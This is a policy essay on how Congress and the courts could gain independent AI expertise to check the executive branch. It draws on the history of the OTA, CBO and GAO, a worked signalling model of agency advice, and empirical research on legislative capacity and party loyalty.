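# Independent AI expertise for legislatures and courts: lessons from the OTA, CBO and GAO

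## How AI could widen the executive's advantage over Congress and the courts

Independent AI expertise is the ability of a legislature or court to check claims about artificial intelligence without relying on the executive branch or the companies that build the systems. In the United States, the need for it comes from the division of the federal government into three branches. The executive, under the president, carries out the laws and includes the civil service, the military and the intelligence agencies. Congress writes the laws, decides what the executive may spend and oversees what it does. The federal courts settle disputes over what the law requires and can order the executive to stop an unlawful action. Executive agencies buy, test and use frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, while Congress and the courts depend largely on others to explain those models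 to them.

Congress has some advisers of its own in its support agencies, nonpartisan bodies inside the legislative branch that give it research, analysis or audits. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, answers members' research requests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office, audits and investigates the executive branch for Congress. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecasts the federal budget and estimates how bills would affect it; these estimates are called scores. Until 1995, Congress also had an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It mainly produced technology assessments, which studied the likely good and bad effects of a technology and usually offered policy options without recommending one. Congress closed the OTA by ending its appropriation, the yearly law that lets an agency spend money,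 but left the statute that created it in force.

### Why Congress built its own agencies

Congress created the OTA in 1972 and the CBO in 1974, and it enlarged the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the GAO around the same time. The CRS report *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) quotes Representative George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, voicing the complaint behind these changes at a hearing in 1963: "We have to take a great deal on faith." Miller said that members were not scientists and lacked the executive's facilities or resources, yet had a duty to make independent judgments and not act as rubber stamps.

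In August of that year Senator Edward Bartlett introduced a bill for a congressional Office of Science and Technology. He complained that the president could call on the whole scientific community, while committees often took their expert advice from the people who had conceived a program and would spend the money if Congress approved it. Little had changed by the House debate of 1972, when Representative Chuck Mosher told colleagues that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies." Mosher said that many proposals for new technologies came from those agencies, and that the agencies supplied the expert witnesses even when the proposals came from elsewhere. He wanted advisers who answered to Congress alone and could help members ask sharper questions and propose better alternatives.

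Peter Blair, who wrote a history of the OTA, reports that many people saw the new agencies as Congress reasserting itself against President Richard Nixon. That was surely part of the reason for them, but lawmakers also worried about the executive's command of the facts when their own party held the White House. Miller and Bartlett were Democrats speaking under Democratic presidents, and Mosher was a Republican speaking under a Republican one. Some members of Congress objected to paying for another bureaucracy and thought the CRS or the GAO could do the work, perhaps for less.

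A branch would now need for AI what Mosher wanted for technology in general. Independent AI capacity consists of people, legal access and tools. The people have to understand how companies build and test AI models. They need legal access to the models, to company and agency records and, for military and intelligence systems, to classified information. The tools are AI systems that the branch controls and its staff can use to run model evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) and to review the large volume of material that a large agency produces. The need for tools is the newest of the three; the 1972 statute barred the OTA from operating laboratories or test facilities. Each part is of little use without the others. Experts without access, for example, would have to take a great deal on faith, as Miller did.

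### How AI may strengthen the executive

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) is a research agenda by three legal scholars. It starts from the hypothesis that further advances in AI will probably strengthen the executive at the expense of the other branches unless policy intervenes. It draws on Rozenshtein's 2025 lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, and on the idea of a "double black box" from Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia. None of this work measures a shift in power. The scholars reason from how the branches behave and what AI systems can do, and some of the mechanisms they propose are better supported than others.

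The mechanism they develop in most detail involves staff. The people who now carry out the president's orders have interests that differ from the president's. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later administration may prosecute those who do break it, and many have moral or political commitments that limit what they will do. Managing nearly three million people is also difficult. Rozenshtein recalls Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower would give orders from the Oval Office, as in the army, and nothing would happen. AI agents, systems that carry out whole tasks on a computer, could take over much of this work without the reluctance. AI could also apply the president's wishes to much lower-level decisions. Rozenshtein describes a "cognitive proxy", a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts, which would check memos and decisions across the agencies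 against what the president would probably prefer. A president can personally follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues, but such a model could estimate the president's position on every wetlands permit and organic food label.

Rozenshtein gives one real precedent for using AI to process federal employees' messages. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration project to cut the federal workforce, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort employees' replies to an email that asked them to accept new terms or resign. The idea that the executive could go on to screen all staff messages for loyalty is conjecture, though nothing in the technology rules it out.

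Employees who resist are also a source of information. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and the Snowden disclosures, all of which came to light because someone inside spoke up. Government AI systems will keep secrets by default, so officials may give them the most controversial work. This mechanism affects what Congress knows more directly than any of the others. Congress has learned much of what it knows about executive wrongdoing through informal channels that no statute created, and if it loses them, it will have to rely more on its formal rights of access.

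Obedience is a design choice, however. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, says only that developers could build government systems to obey without question unless the law requires otherwise. Suppliers may also disagree with the government about how their systems are used. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin granted the AI company Anthropic a preliminary injunction against the Department of Defense, which had designated the company a supply chain risk in a dispute over the rules for military uses of AI. So for now a vendor can provide some of the resistance that civil servants used to provide. It is a weak substitute, because Congress does not appoint vendors and cannot count on them to hold out. The Institute for Law & AI's version of *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* lists twelve current strains on the checks that remain, including government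 attempts to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards and the mass firing of inspectors general, the watchdogs inside the agencies.

The speed of AI systems is a separate problem for the courts. A court can halt a government action by injunction, but someone must first notice the action, sue and persuade a judge before the action is complete. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that AI systems acting together at machine pace may often finish before that happens. The people harmed would then have to seek a remedy afterward, which is harder to win against the federal government and may not make up for the loss.

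Rozenshtein uses an invented scenario to show the same problem for Congress. At 3:47 one morning, a foreign system probes the electrical grid. American military AI detects the probe within 30 milliseconds, selects a counterattack in less than a second and disrupts the other country's networks within three minutes. An officer learns of it at 3:51, the president over breakfast, and congressional leaders later in the day from CNN. Congress could not review such an operation while it was running, but commanders must have authorized the system in advance to strike back. Members could examine that standing authorization and the system's test results months earlier, provided they can obtain them and have staff who can understand them. O'Keefe also favors review in advance, and proposes that the executive get Congress's approval for each AI system it wants to use in the functions most open to abuse,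 such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence.

Secrecy makes such advance review hard. In *The Double Black Box*, Deeks (2025) describes two boxes, one inside the other. The inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning its users and even its programmers generally cannot follow. The outer box is national security classification, which keeps Congress, the courts and the public from seeing what the executive does. In an earlier Just Security essay of the same title, Deeks notes that Congress already conducts this kind of oversight with few staff and limited expertise, and that courts largely defer to the executive in such cases. Overseers who struggled to learn whether a secret program was lawful must now also work out whether a bad decision came from an algorithm's error or a person's. Deeks argues that outside review is needed because secrecy breeds sloppiness and groupthink even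 among well-meaning officials.

An opaque AI system frees the officials who rely on it from having to justify themselves to anyone who can press them for reasons. It may not help the executive in every respect, though, since those officials cannot fully explain its advice either. AI may also obscure who took an action. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that an AI agent acting online need not reveal that it works for the government, and a person who cannot tell who caused a harm does not know whom to sue.

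The executive also has more places to use AI than Congress or the courts because it has more to do. According to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, the government's inventory for April 2026 listed 3,611 uses of AI across the executive branch, of which 1,818 were deployed or in pilot. We can infer little from this total about how much authority any one system has, but a single use can have a large effect. Rozenshtein says that in Project Maven, the Pentagon's video analysis program, 20 people with AI do what once took 2,000.

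Gains on that scale could change the effect of laws without a vote in Congress. Legislators have written harsh penalties expecting that prosecutors and agencies would have time only for serious cases. Rozenshtein argues that if AI let the executive detect and pursue every violation, the same statutes would produce far more punishment than Congress intended. He also predicts more frequent emergencies, in which presidents claim broad powers, and enough government messaging to drown out other speakers. These last two mechanisms are the most speculative, and better technical advice would do the least to counter them. For example, a member of Congress who fully understands a cyberattack may still vote to let the president handle it.

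### What pulls the other way

Governments adopt software slowly and clumsily. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the best AI systems had yet to transform how the executive branch works, and they expected the government to keep lagging behind private firms. This delay gives Congress and the courts some time, though perhaps not much. In April 2025 the White House budget office told every agency to speed up its use of AI, and Rozenshtein reports that federal uses of generative AI rose ninefold in one year.

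A faster executive could also benefit citizens. Rozenshtein expects AI to bring faster service, better compliance with the law and less bias. Some of the friction that protects citizens from abuse also keeps lawful and popular policies from reaching them. O'Keefe and colleagues disagree among themselves about how far automation should go, but none of them wants AI kept out of public administration. They are concerned with the balance between the branches, which Congress could restore by strengthening itself as well as by restraining the president.

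AI might help Congress and the courts narrow the executive's advantage. Open questions in the research agenda include whether AI systems could audit the executive's systems without exposing sensitive information, help members negotiate and draft bills fast enough to answer an abuse, or send committees automatic updates on how agencies use AI. For the courts, the questions include which tools would narrow the gap without harming other judicial values, and whether designers could build government AI to comply with court orders automatically. Another possibility in the agenda is that courts with expertise comparable to the executive's would have less reason to defer to it. Several of these ideas concern features of the executive's own systems, so the executive would have to build them in or Congress would have to require it to.

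Acting is harder for Congress than for the president, because hundreds of members, divided by party, have to agree first, while the president can simply give orders. Rozenshtein proposes restoring the OTA, expanding AI expertise at the CRS and giving courts their own technical experts, but concedes that legislators and judges might understand AI and still give way to the executive. In June 2026, Axios similarly said in *AI oversight gap could leave a lasting legacy* that Congress had ceded much of its power to the executive and was unlikely to act on AI without wider agreement in the administration and among lawmakers.

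### Who holds AI expertise in the executive at the end of 2026

The federal government has adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the names of the executive's AI bodies have recently changed. Terrill (2026) notes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate.

The main civilian AI testing body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's page now lists it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, and assesses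 foreign models. The six duties NIST lists for it also include coordinating with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, but none involves Congress or the courts.

The center's work shows how an agency learns things that outsiders don't know. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions developed with the center on a subject the government chose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. The models answered most of the time even when they recognized that a question could serve harmful ends. Scale kept the test data private because models learn from widely circulated tests, which makes their scores less meaningful. An adviser to Congress who works only from public benchmarks has weaker evidence than people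 with access to a private one.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence service, now makes the most sensitive judgments about AI models. Executive Order 14409, which the White House published in June 2026 as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. The order also directs the Treasury to work with the Defense and Homeland Security departments to secure the deployment of frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

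On October 4, 2026, President Donald Trump also announced a coordinating body called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office (ABC News, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead...*). The group reports to the president and the White House chief of staff.

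Executive agencies that test AI models have to share little of what they learn. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service found that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The halt does not seem to have been total, because NIST has since listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month. In August the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not made the framework public by September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework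 for testing AI models remains hidden*).

O'Keefe argues that the separation of powers makes it unwise for Congress to rely on bodies such as CAISI for information, however competent they are. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists makes a related complaint about the NSA, which both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the agency checks for mistakes. The federation wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research centers as independent assessors. Those centers have the staff and secure facilities and might well catch errors, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, so Congress would still be learning about the executive's AI from the executive's contractors, much as Bartlett complained in 1963.

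## Finding out what a legislature lacks: information, expertise or the will to use them

Suppose a benefits agency starts using an AI system to decide which claims to pay, and the congressional committee that oversees the agency does nothing. This inaction could have several causes that look the same to an outsider. The committee may never have received the system's test results. It may have the results but employ nobody who can judge them. Or its members may have both the results and good staff but still prefer not to look, because the president belongs to their party or the subject wins no votes.

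The remedy depends on what the legislature lacks. A committee that cannot get an AI system's test results needs a legal right to them and a way to enforce it. One that has the results but cannot interpret them needs people who have built or tested such systems. Hiring experts would do little for a majority that does not want to know, though they might still help the minority party, if it could commission their work, or the public, if they published it. A designer who mistakes a lack of will for a lack of expertise may build an office that nobody consults.

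James Madison drew this distinction in 1788, when he wrote that good government needs both fidelity to the happiness of the people and knowledge of how to bring it about. He added that American governments had paid too little attention to the knowledge. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, quotes this passage and complains that political scientists still study how legislators respond to the public more than what legislators know. Those who do study what legislators know often group information and expertise under legislative capacity, which can also include money, staff and legal powers. Their evidence is therefore more useful for telling whether a legislature lacks capacity or will than for telling whether it lacks information or expertise.

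### Why the executive knows more than the legislature

The German sociologist Max Weber thought that officials keep legislatures ignorant on purpose. In a passage that appears in English in Harper's *Official Secrets and Bureaucratic Warfare* (2009), Weber calls the "official secret" an invention of bureaucracy and says officials defend it well beyond what their work requires. He says they fight a legislature's attempts to learn from its own experts or from interest groups because they welcome "a poorly informed and hence a powerless legislature." Weber wanted parliament to have committees and a right of inquiry so that members could inspect files and question officials. These powers address a lack of information, but members must also be able to understand the files. They were more likely to understand a ministry's correspondence than they are to understand an AI model's test logs.

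The economist William Niskanen made a related argument about costs in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). An agency is usually the only supplier of its service and alone knows what the service costs to produce, while the legislature knows only what the service is worth to it. The agency can therefore offer a single package at a single price. If each safety inspection costs $6, and Congress values the first at $10, the second at $9 and so on, a Congress that knew the cost would buy four or five. The agency, which wants a large budget, can offer nine inspections for $54 or none at all. Congress values nine inspections at exactly $54, so it has no reason to refuse, but it gets no net benefit.

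Niskanen's agency can do this only because nobody else can estimate its costs and Congress accepts its offer without bargaining. Real committees can ask for alternatives, cut the request or send auditors. Scholars disagree about how much such efforts achieve. According to *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994), some assume that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounts to abdicating it. Others point to how much oversight legislatures do and assume that it is enough. In Lupia and McCubbins's own model, how much a legislature learns depends on arrangements it can choose, such as how hard it is for an outsider to raise an alarm.

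The idea of an alarm comes from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which distinguishes two ways of watching an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, a committee examines some of the agency's work on its own initiative to look for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens, companies and interest groups the means to notice problems and complain about them, for example by requiring agencies to announce their plans and take comments. Members then spend their time on complaints that somebody cared enough to make. A Congress that rarely patrols may still be well informed, so its inactivity does not prove neglect.

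Fire-alarm oversight, in which Congress relies on outsiders to report problems, works when someone outside the agency can tell that something has gone wrong. A factory owner notices a new regulation, but a person whom an algorithm has ranked slightly higher for a tax audit may never find out. Almost no outsiders are in a position to complain about classified systems, and the use of AI agents may leave fewer insiders who could. For uses like these, Congress would have to patrol, looking for problems itself, and it would need experts to do that.

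A legislature also has to give somebody a reason to become an expert. Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel studied this problem in a series of papers between 1987 and 1990. As Zelizer summarizes their theory, a single legislator has no incentive to master a technical subject and no credible way to share the knowledge with colleagues. In the theory, the legislature addresses this by giving committee members special rights over bills in their field, and in return they study the field and report to the chamber. Their colleagues can trust the report as long as the committee's preferences are not too far from their own, and they can more easily trust a committee whose members have varied politics. A support agency gives the legislature another way to get expertise, because the agency's staff work for salaries instead of power over bills, and they have no bills of their own to promote.

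### How much an interested adviser can reveal

Congress could also ask the executive. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave economists the standard model of taking advice from an interested party. A better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Sending the message has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, and the receiver cannot check it.

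Suppose a committee must decide what share of an agency's casework an AI system may handle, from 0 to 1. The right share depends on how reliable the system is. The agency has tested the system and knows the right share exactly, while the committee knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The committee's loss is the square of its error, so if the right share is 0.7 and the committee allows 0.5, the loss is 0.04. The agency wants a share higher than the right one by *b*, and the committee knows this. Lecture slides from Columbia University teach the model using the same assumptions of equally likely values and squared errors.

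With no information, the committee does best to choose 0.5. Its expected loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

Now let *b* be 0.1. The agency cannot report the right share and expect the committee to believe it. If the committee took its figures at face value, the agency would add 0.1 to each of them. If the committee then subtracted 0.1, the agency would add 0.2, and so on. But the agency can make a vaguer statement that it has no reason to falsify, which is whether the right share is below or above 0.3. The committee then picks the middle of the stated range, 0.15 for "below 0.3" and 0.65 for "above 0.3". When the right share is exactly 0.3, the agency would like 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it does not care which statement it makes. For any other right share, it does better by telling the truth. If the dividing line were anywhere else, the agency would sometimes gain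 by lying.

Within a band of width *w*, the committee's average loss is *w*²/12. The right share falls in the lower band 30% of the time and in the upper band 70% of the time, so the overall average loss is 0.3 × 0.09/12 + 0.7 × 0.49/12, or about 0.031. The agency cannot credibly be more precise, because each band has to be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, here 0.4, and three such bands would not fit between 0 and 1. With two bands, the dividing line is at 1/2 − 2*b*, so it moves down as the agency's bias grows and reaches zero when *b* is 0.25. From that point on, the agency cannot credibly tell the committee anything, and the average loss returns to 0.083.

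Suppose instead that Congress has its own office, which shares the committee's goals but knows far less than the agency. The office can tell only which of four equal bands contains the right share. Its advice reduces the loss to 0.25²/12, or about 0.005, which is roughly a sixth of the loss that remains after the agency's advice.

The committee could also let the agency decide. The agency would then overshoot by 0.1 every time, giving the committee a loss of 0.010.

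| What the committee does when *b* = 0.1 | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Decides with no information | 0.083 |
| Decides on the agency's advice | 0.031 |
| Decides after its own office says which half the number is in | 0.021 |
| Lets the agency decide | 0.010 |
| Decides after its own office says which quarter the number is in | 0.005 |

A committee without its own experts does better by delegating the decision to the agency than by acting on its advice, so delegating may be sensible even if the committee does not fully trust the agency. An office that could give only very crude information would not change that, but one that can identify which quarter of the range contains the right answer makes it worthwhile for the committee to keep the decision. Honesty matters more than precision here. An office that knew the exact answer but leaned the agency's way by only 0.02 would leave the committee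 with a loss of about 0.0065, slightly more than the loss with an honest office that could identify only the quarter.

The mistrust hurts the agency too. It loses about 0.041 when the committee has only its word to go on. If it could prove its figures, the committee would choose the right share and the agency would lose 0.010. Some officials should therefore welcome an outside check on what they say, a possibility Weber did not allow for.

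The model makes several simplifying assumptions. Its agency faces no penalty for lying, whereas Congress can punish a lie by cutting the agency's budget the following year. The agency also knows the right answer exactly, which users of an opaque AI system often do not. Congress is treated as a single decision-maker with agreed goals. Most importantly, the model leaves out legislators who do not want to know, because it assumes that errors always hurt the committee and ignorance never helps it. Members of a real committee may benefit from ignorance if knowledge would oblige them to confront a president of their own party or take an unpopular position. An accurate office would be worth little to them, however much it was worth to the public.

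### Whether capacity changes what happens

If legislative capacity matters, presidents should behave differently when Congress has more of it. Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, tested this with executive orders, the directives presidents use to tell agencies how to carry out the law. They compared the number of non-ceremonial orders issued each year from 1905 to 2013 under unified government and under divided government, when the opposing party held at least one chamber of Congress. Divided government was associated with 55% more orders a year from 1905 to 1944, but 10% fewer from 1945 to 2013.

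Their explanation is that the earlier Congress was too weak to write detailed laws. In 1914 its committees had little more than 300 staff between them, and until 1946 Congress typically borrowed experts from the agencies it was supposed to watch. A president who faced a hostile Congress could interpret its vague laws as he liked and bypass it. Congress then built up the GAO and the future CRS and nearly doubled its committee staff between 1946 and 1950, which allowed it to write more detailed laws and check whether the president followed them.

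To test this explanation, Bolton and Thrower stopped splitting the data at 1945 and instead let the effect of divided government vary with Congress's spending or the size of its committee staff. The results for both measures matched their predictions. They estimate that divided government is associated with more orders when Congress has fewer than very roughly 1,000 committee staff, and with fewer orders above that level.

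Legislatures should not use that number as a hiring target. The early period contains only six years of divided government, although the result holds when Bolton and Thrower use the ideological distance between president and Congress instead. The staff figures for most years before 1947 are interpolated from a few known ones. The 10% fall after 1945 is less certain than the 55% rise before it, and narrowly loses statistical significance if the second period starts in 1946. Congress also passed laws in 1935 and 1946 requiring the executive to publish its orders and announce its rules in advance, so nobody can say how much of the change came from experts and how much from better access to information.

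Jon Rogowski, who studied unilateral presidential action with Aaron Kaufman, said in the Niskanen Center podcast episode *Do presidents have the power to act alone?* that presidents often act alone by means other than executive orders, especially under divided government. Some of the fall in orders may therefore be a switch to less visible tools.

*Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems*, by Barber, Bolton and Thrower, covers 24,232 governors' orders from all 50 states between 1993 and 2013. Governors facing an opposed legislature were freer to act alone when it was polarized and had a slim majority, or when it lacked tools such as the power to review regulations. Thrower told Vanderbilt University in *When legislatures can and can't check executive powers* (2019) that the outcome depends on the legislature's "capacity to retaliate." A support agency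 can supply the knowledge a legislature needs to retaliate, but not the votes or legal powers.

Zelizer's field experiments come closer to isolating the effect of knowledge. The first took place in an unnamed state with part-time legislators and few staff. A staffer for the legislature's Veterans Caucus met members one at a time and briefed them on veterans bills, using a one-page report on the problem, the current law, the proposed change and its cost. The experiment covered 16 bills and 76 of the 99 members of the lower house. Zelizer chose four bills at random for each member's briefing and used the other 12 for comparison. Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others.

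To check whether the briefings had only reminded members that the bills existed, Zelizer looked separately at bills that reached the floor, which members would have heard of anyway. The effect was about the same for those bills (5.8 percentage points) as for the rest (5.2).

One of the bills had a serious drafting error at the time of the briefings. Members briefed on it were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it than other members, 93% of whom voted yes. This is a hopeful sign that legislators will act on bad news about a bill. But the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so some members may have acted on an objection that no longer applied. Zelizer also singled out the bill after the fact and warns that it may not be typical.

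The briefings mainly persuaded members who were already inclined to support the sponsor's bills and left the others unmoved. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018), the published article, describes this as polarization. Good advice may therefore help members act on the views they hold without bringing the parties closer together. A later experiment in the dissertation suggests that the format matters, since group deliberation among legislators seemed to reduce the partisan divide in support for bills.

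Veterans bills in a state with few legislative staff are an easy case. Almost nobody objects to them, no veterans' group had a registered lobbyist in the state, and the chamber had no veterans committee. Zelizer concedes that a one-page report would probably not change a US senator's position on Obamacare. Cosponsoring a bill is also much easier than confronting an executive agency. The result may apply best to technical questions on which the parties have not yet taken sides, including some questions about AI.

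Some years earlier, the same legislature had lost a source of advice when it abolished its joint committee on veterans affairs in a wider reorganization. Afterwards, the share of veterans bills that the median member cosponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7% in the House and from 15.9% to 10.5% in the Senate. Cosponsorship of other bills did not fall in the same way. Zelizer treats this as suggestive, since something else may have changed at the same time.

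Who gives the advice seems to matter too. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two states between 2016 and 2018 and concludes that a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate public advocate or professional lobbyists did.

The most direct test for a support agency is what happened after Congress closed the OTA in 1995. In *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2022), Ban, Park and You assembled records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They studied committees before and after the closure using a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups change over the same period. Committees that had relied most on information produced inside Congress invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses after the OTA closed.

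Committees called fewer outside experts after losing their in-house ones. Ban and colleagues argue that a committee needs its own resources to select and arrange expert witnesses. If that is right, outside volunteers and university scientists cannot easily replace an in-house office, because the committee needs someone on the inside to find them and work out what to ask. However, the new House majority cut other parts of Congress's internal resources in 1995, and the drop may partly reflect those cuts. A count of witnesses also does not show whether the laws that followed were any worse.

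### Party loyalty and the demand for advice

An office also needs members and committees to ask for its work and use it. This demand depends heavily on party. In the same hearing records, Ban and colleagues found that committees invited executive officials at higher rates when one party held both the presidency and Congress. Under divided government, committees turned instead to think tanks, universities and witnesses from within Congress, especially on the president's priorities. Demand for a congressional office's work may therefore be highest when the president's opponents run the committees.

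Committees also called more researchers and officials when they were exploring a subject, and more unions, trade associations and membership groups once they had a bill to promote. An adviser who reports after the chair has settled on a bill may find that the committee is no longer seeking information.

Committees' use of science also varies with party control. Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), matched 49,345 committee reports and hearing documents with the scientific papers they cite. Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science 196 more times on average over the next two-year Congress. The committee could call on the same support agencies before and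 after, so access to experts is unlikely to explain the change.

The parties also cite different science. Both sides cited only 5 to 6% of the papers, compared with the 12 to 13% expected if party made no difference. Furnas and colleagues give the example of two think tank reports on the minimum wage. The left-leaning report drew on research about how the gains are distributed, and the right-leaning one on research about lost jobs. Together they cited 62 papers, only one of which appeared in both reports.

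Distrust may be part of the reason. In a survey of about 3,500 congressional staffers, officials, lobbyists and other political professionals, 61.2% of Democrats but only 22.8% of Republicans rated the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, as very trustworthy on public policy. Republicans could be suspicious of a new AI office from the start if it recruited mainly from the same scientific circles.

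These figures have limits. People cite papers in public documents to support an argument, so the citations may reveal little about what members learned in private. Republicans may use other kinds of evidence, although a preliminary check of hearing witnesses found no sign that they relied more on people from outside research. American scientists are mostly Democrats and may choose subjects that interest Democratic politicians. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) reports that the papers both parties cite have unusual influence. These made up 6.7% of nearly 200,000 papers, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science*.

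Skeptics attribute weak oversight to party loyalty rather than ignorance. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that Congress and the president compete when different parties control them and mostly cooperate when the same party does. On this view, a committee that ignores an agency's AI system under a friendly president would also ignore an expert report about it, and a hostile committee would find something to attack without a report. Members also have personal reasons to leave oversight to others. It takes time, its benefits go to everyone, and members gain more from a good performance at a public hearing than from a careful question.

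Legislators may not want information that bears on their own reelection. Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, ran a field experiment with state legislators and found that most were not interested in learning about public opinion and so misjudged what their constituents wanted. Legislators who decline this information could easily ignore a report on AI model evaluations too.

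The skeptics' account does not explain a good deal of congressional oversight. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) uses new data to argue that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein agrees that Congress is badly designed for oversight but finds that its oversight still has a significant effect on agencies. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) see policy reasons for committees to oversee agencies even when one party controls both branches. Miller, Bartlett and Mosher made their complaints under presidents of their own party.

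A lack of expertise can also weaken the will to ask. A member who would need months to understand an AI system has good reason to spend the time on something else. When advice was easy to get, legislators took it. All 76 members whom Zelizer's staffer approached agreed to a briefing. They were not facing a fight with their own party, so this shows only that some demand exists when there is little political conflict. An office can also be useful to a future majority. Party control can change in a single election, but recruiting AI experts and getting them security clearances takes much longer.

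The skeptics are probably right about when Congress will challenge a president, but capacity seems to affect how well it can do so. Bolton and Thrower's results fit this view, since presidents who faced opposition in Congress issued fewer executive orders only after Congress had built up its staff. Their theory also implies that a capable Congress gives a president of its own party more freedom, so expertise alone would not lead the president's allies to act as a check.

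A committee's past requests to the executive can help show whether it lacks information, expertise or will. Requests that an agency refused or only partly answered suggest a lack of information. If the agency answered in full and the committee never followed up, the committee may have had nobody who could understand the answers, especially if it does follow up on subjects where it has specialist staff. If the committee pressed an agency hard under one president and dropped the matter under the next, with the same staff and rights of access, new experts would probably not revive its interest.

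## The Office of Technology Assessment: how it worked and why Congress closed it

Congress set up the OTA mainly to give its committees expertise they lacked, but the idea behind the office was broader. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, traces technology assessment to Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee in the 1960s. Daddario was worried about the environment and wanted a way to foresee the good and bad effects of new technologies so that people could manage them better. Some witnesses suspected a plan to regulate industry. The economist Larry Ruff told the subcommittee that societies are too complex for any committee to work out the effects of technology, even after the fact, and that Congress would do better to make polluters pay a fee. Other critics derided the idea as "technology arrestment". Daddario replied that the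 office would inform Congress and would have no regulatory role. The bill's supporters came to rely more on the argument that Congress needed advice from outside the executive branch. Kunkle considers this need the most important reason for the OTA's creation.

Members were also wary of giving up power to a new body. In the 1972 House debate, Delbert Latta, an Ohio Republican, objected that a committee report had called the OTA's board "policymaking". John Davis, the Georgia Democrat in charge of the bill, agreed that the word was a poor choice and promised that the office would make no policy for Congress. As a result, in Kunkle's view, the OTA mostly answered requests and gave few early warnings of its own.

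### How the OTA made a study

The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 put the office under a Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives. Each party held half of each chamber's seats, so neither could win a vote without support from at least one member of the other. The director sat on the board without a vote, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The board set the office's policies, appointed the director for up to six years and could remove the director sooner. Critics of the office rarely mention two of its legal powers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the board could issue subpoenas by majority vote, and executive agencies had to give the OTA the information it asked for.

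A committee chair could order a study from the OTA, either on their own or for the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board could also order one, and the director could start one after consulting the board. Other members of Congress could not. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that this made the OTA different from the Library of Congress, which takes requests from individual members. The rule protected a small staff from hundreds of competing requests, but it also meant that most members never had the OTA working for them.

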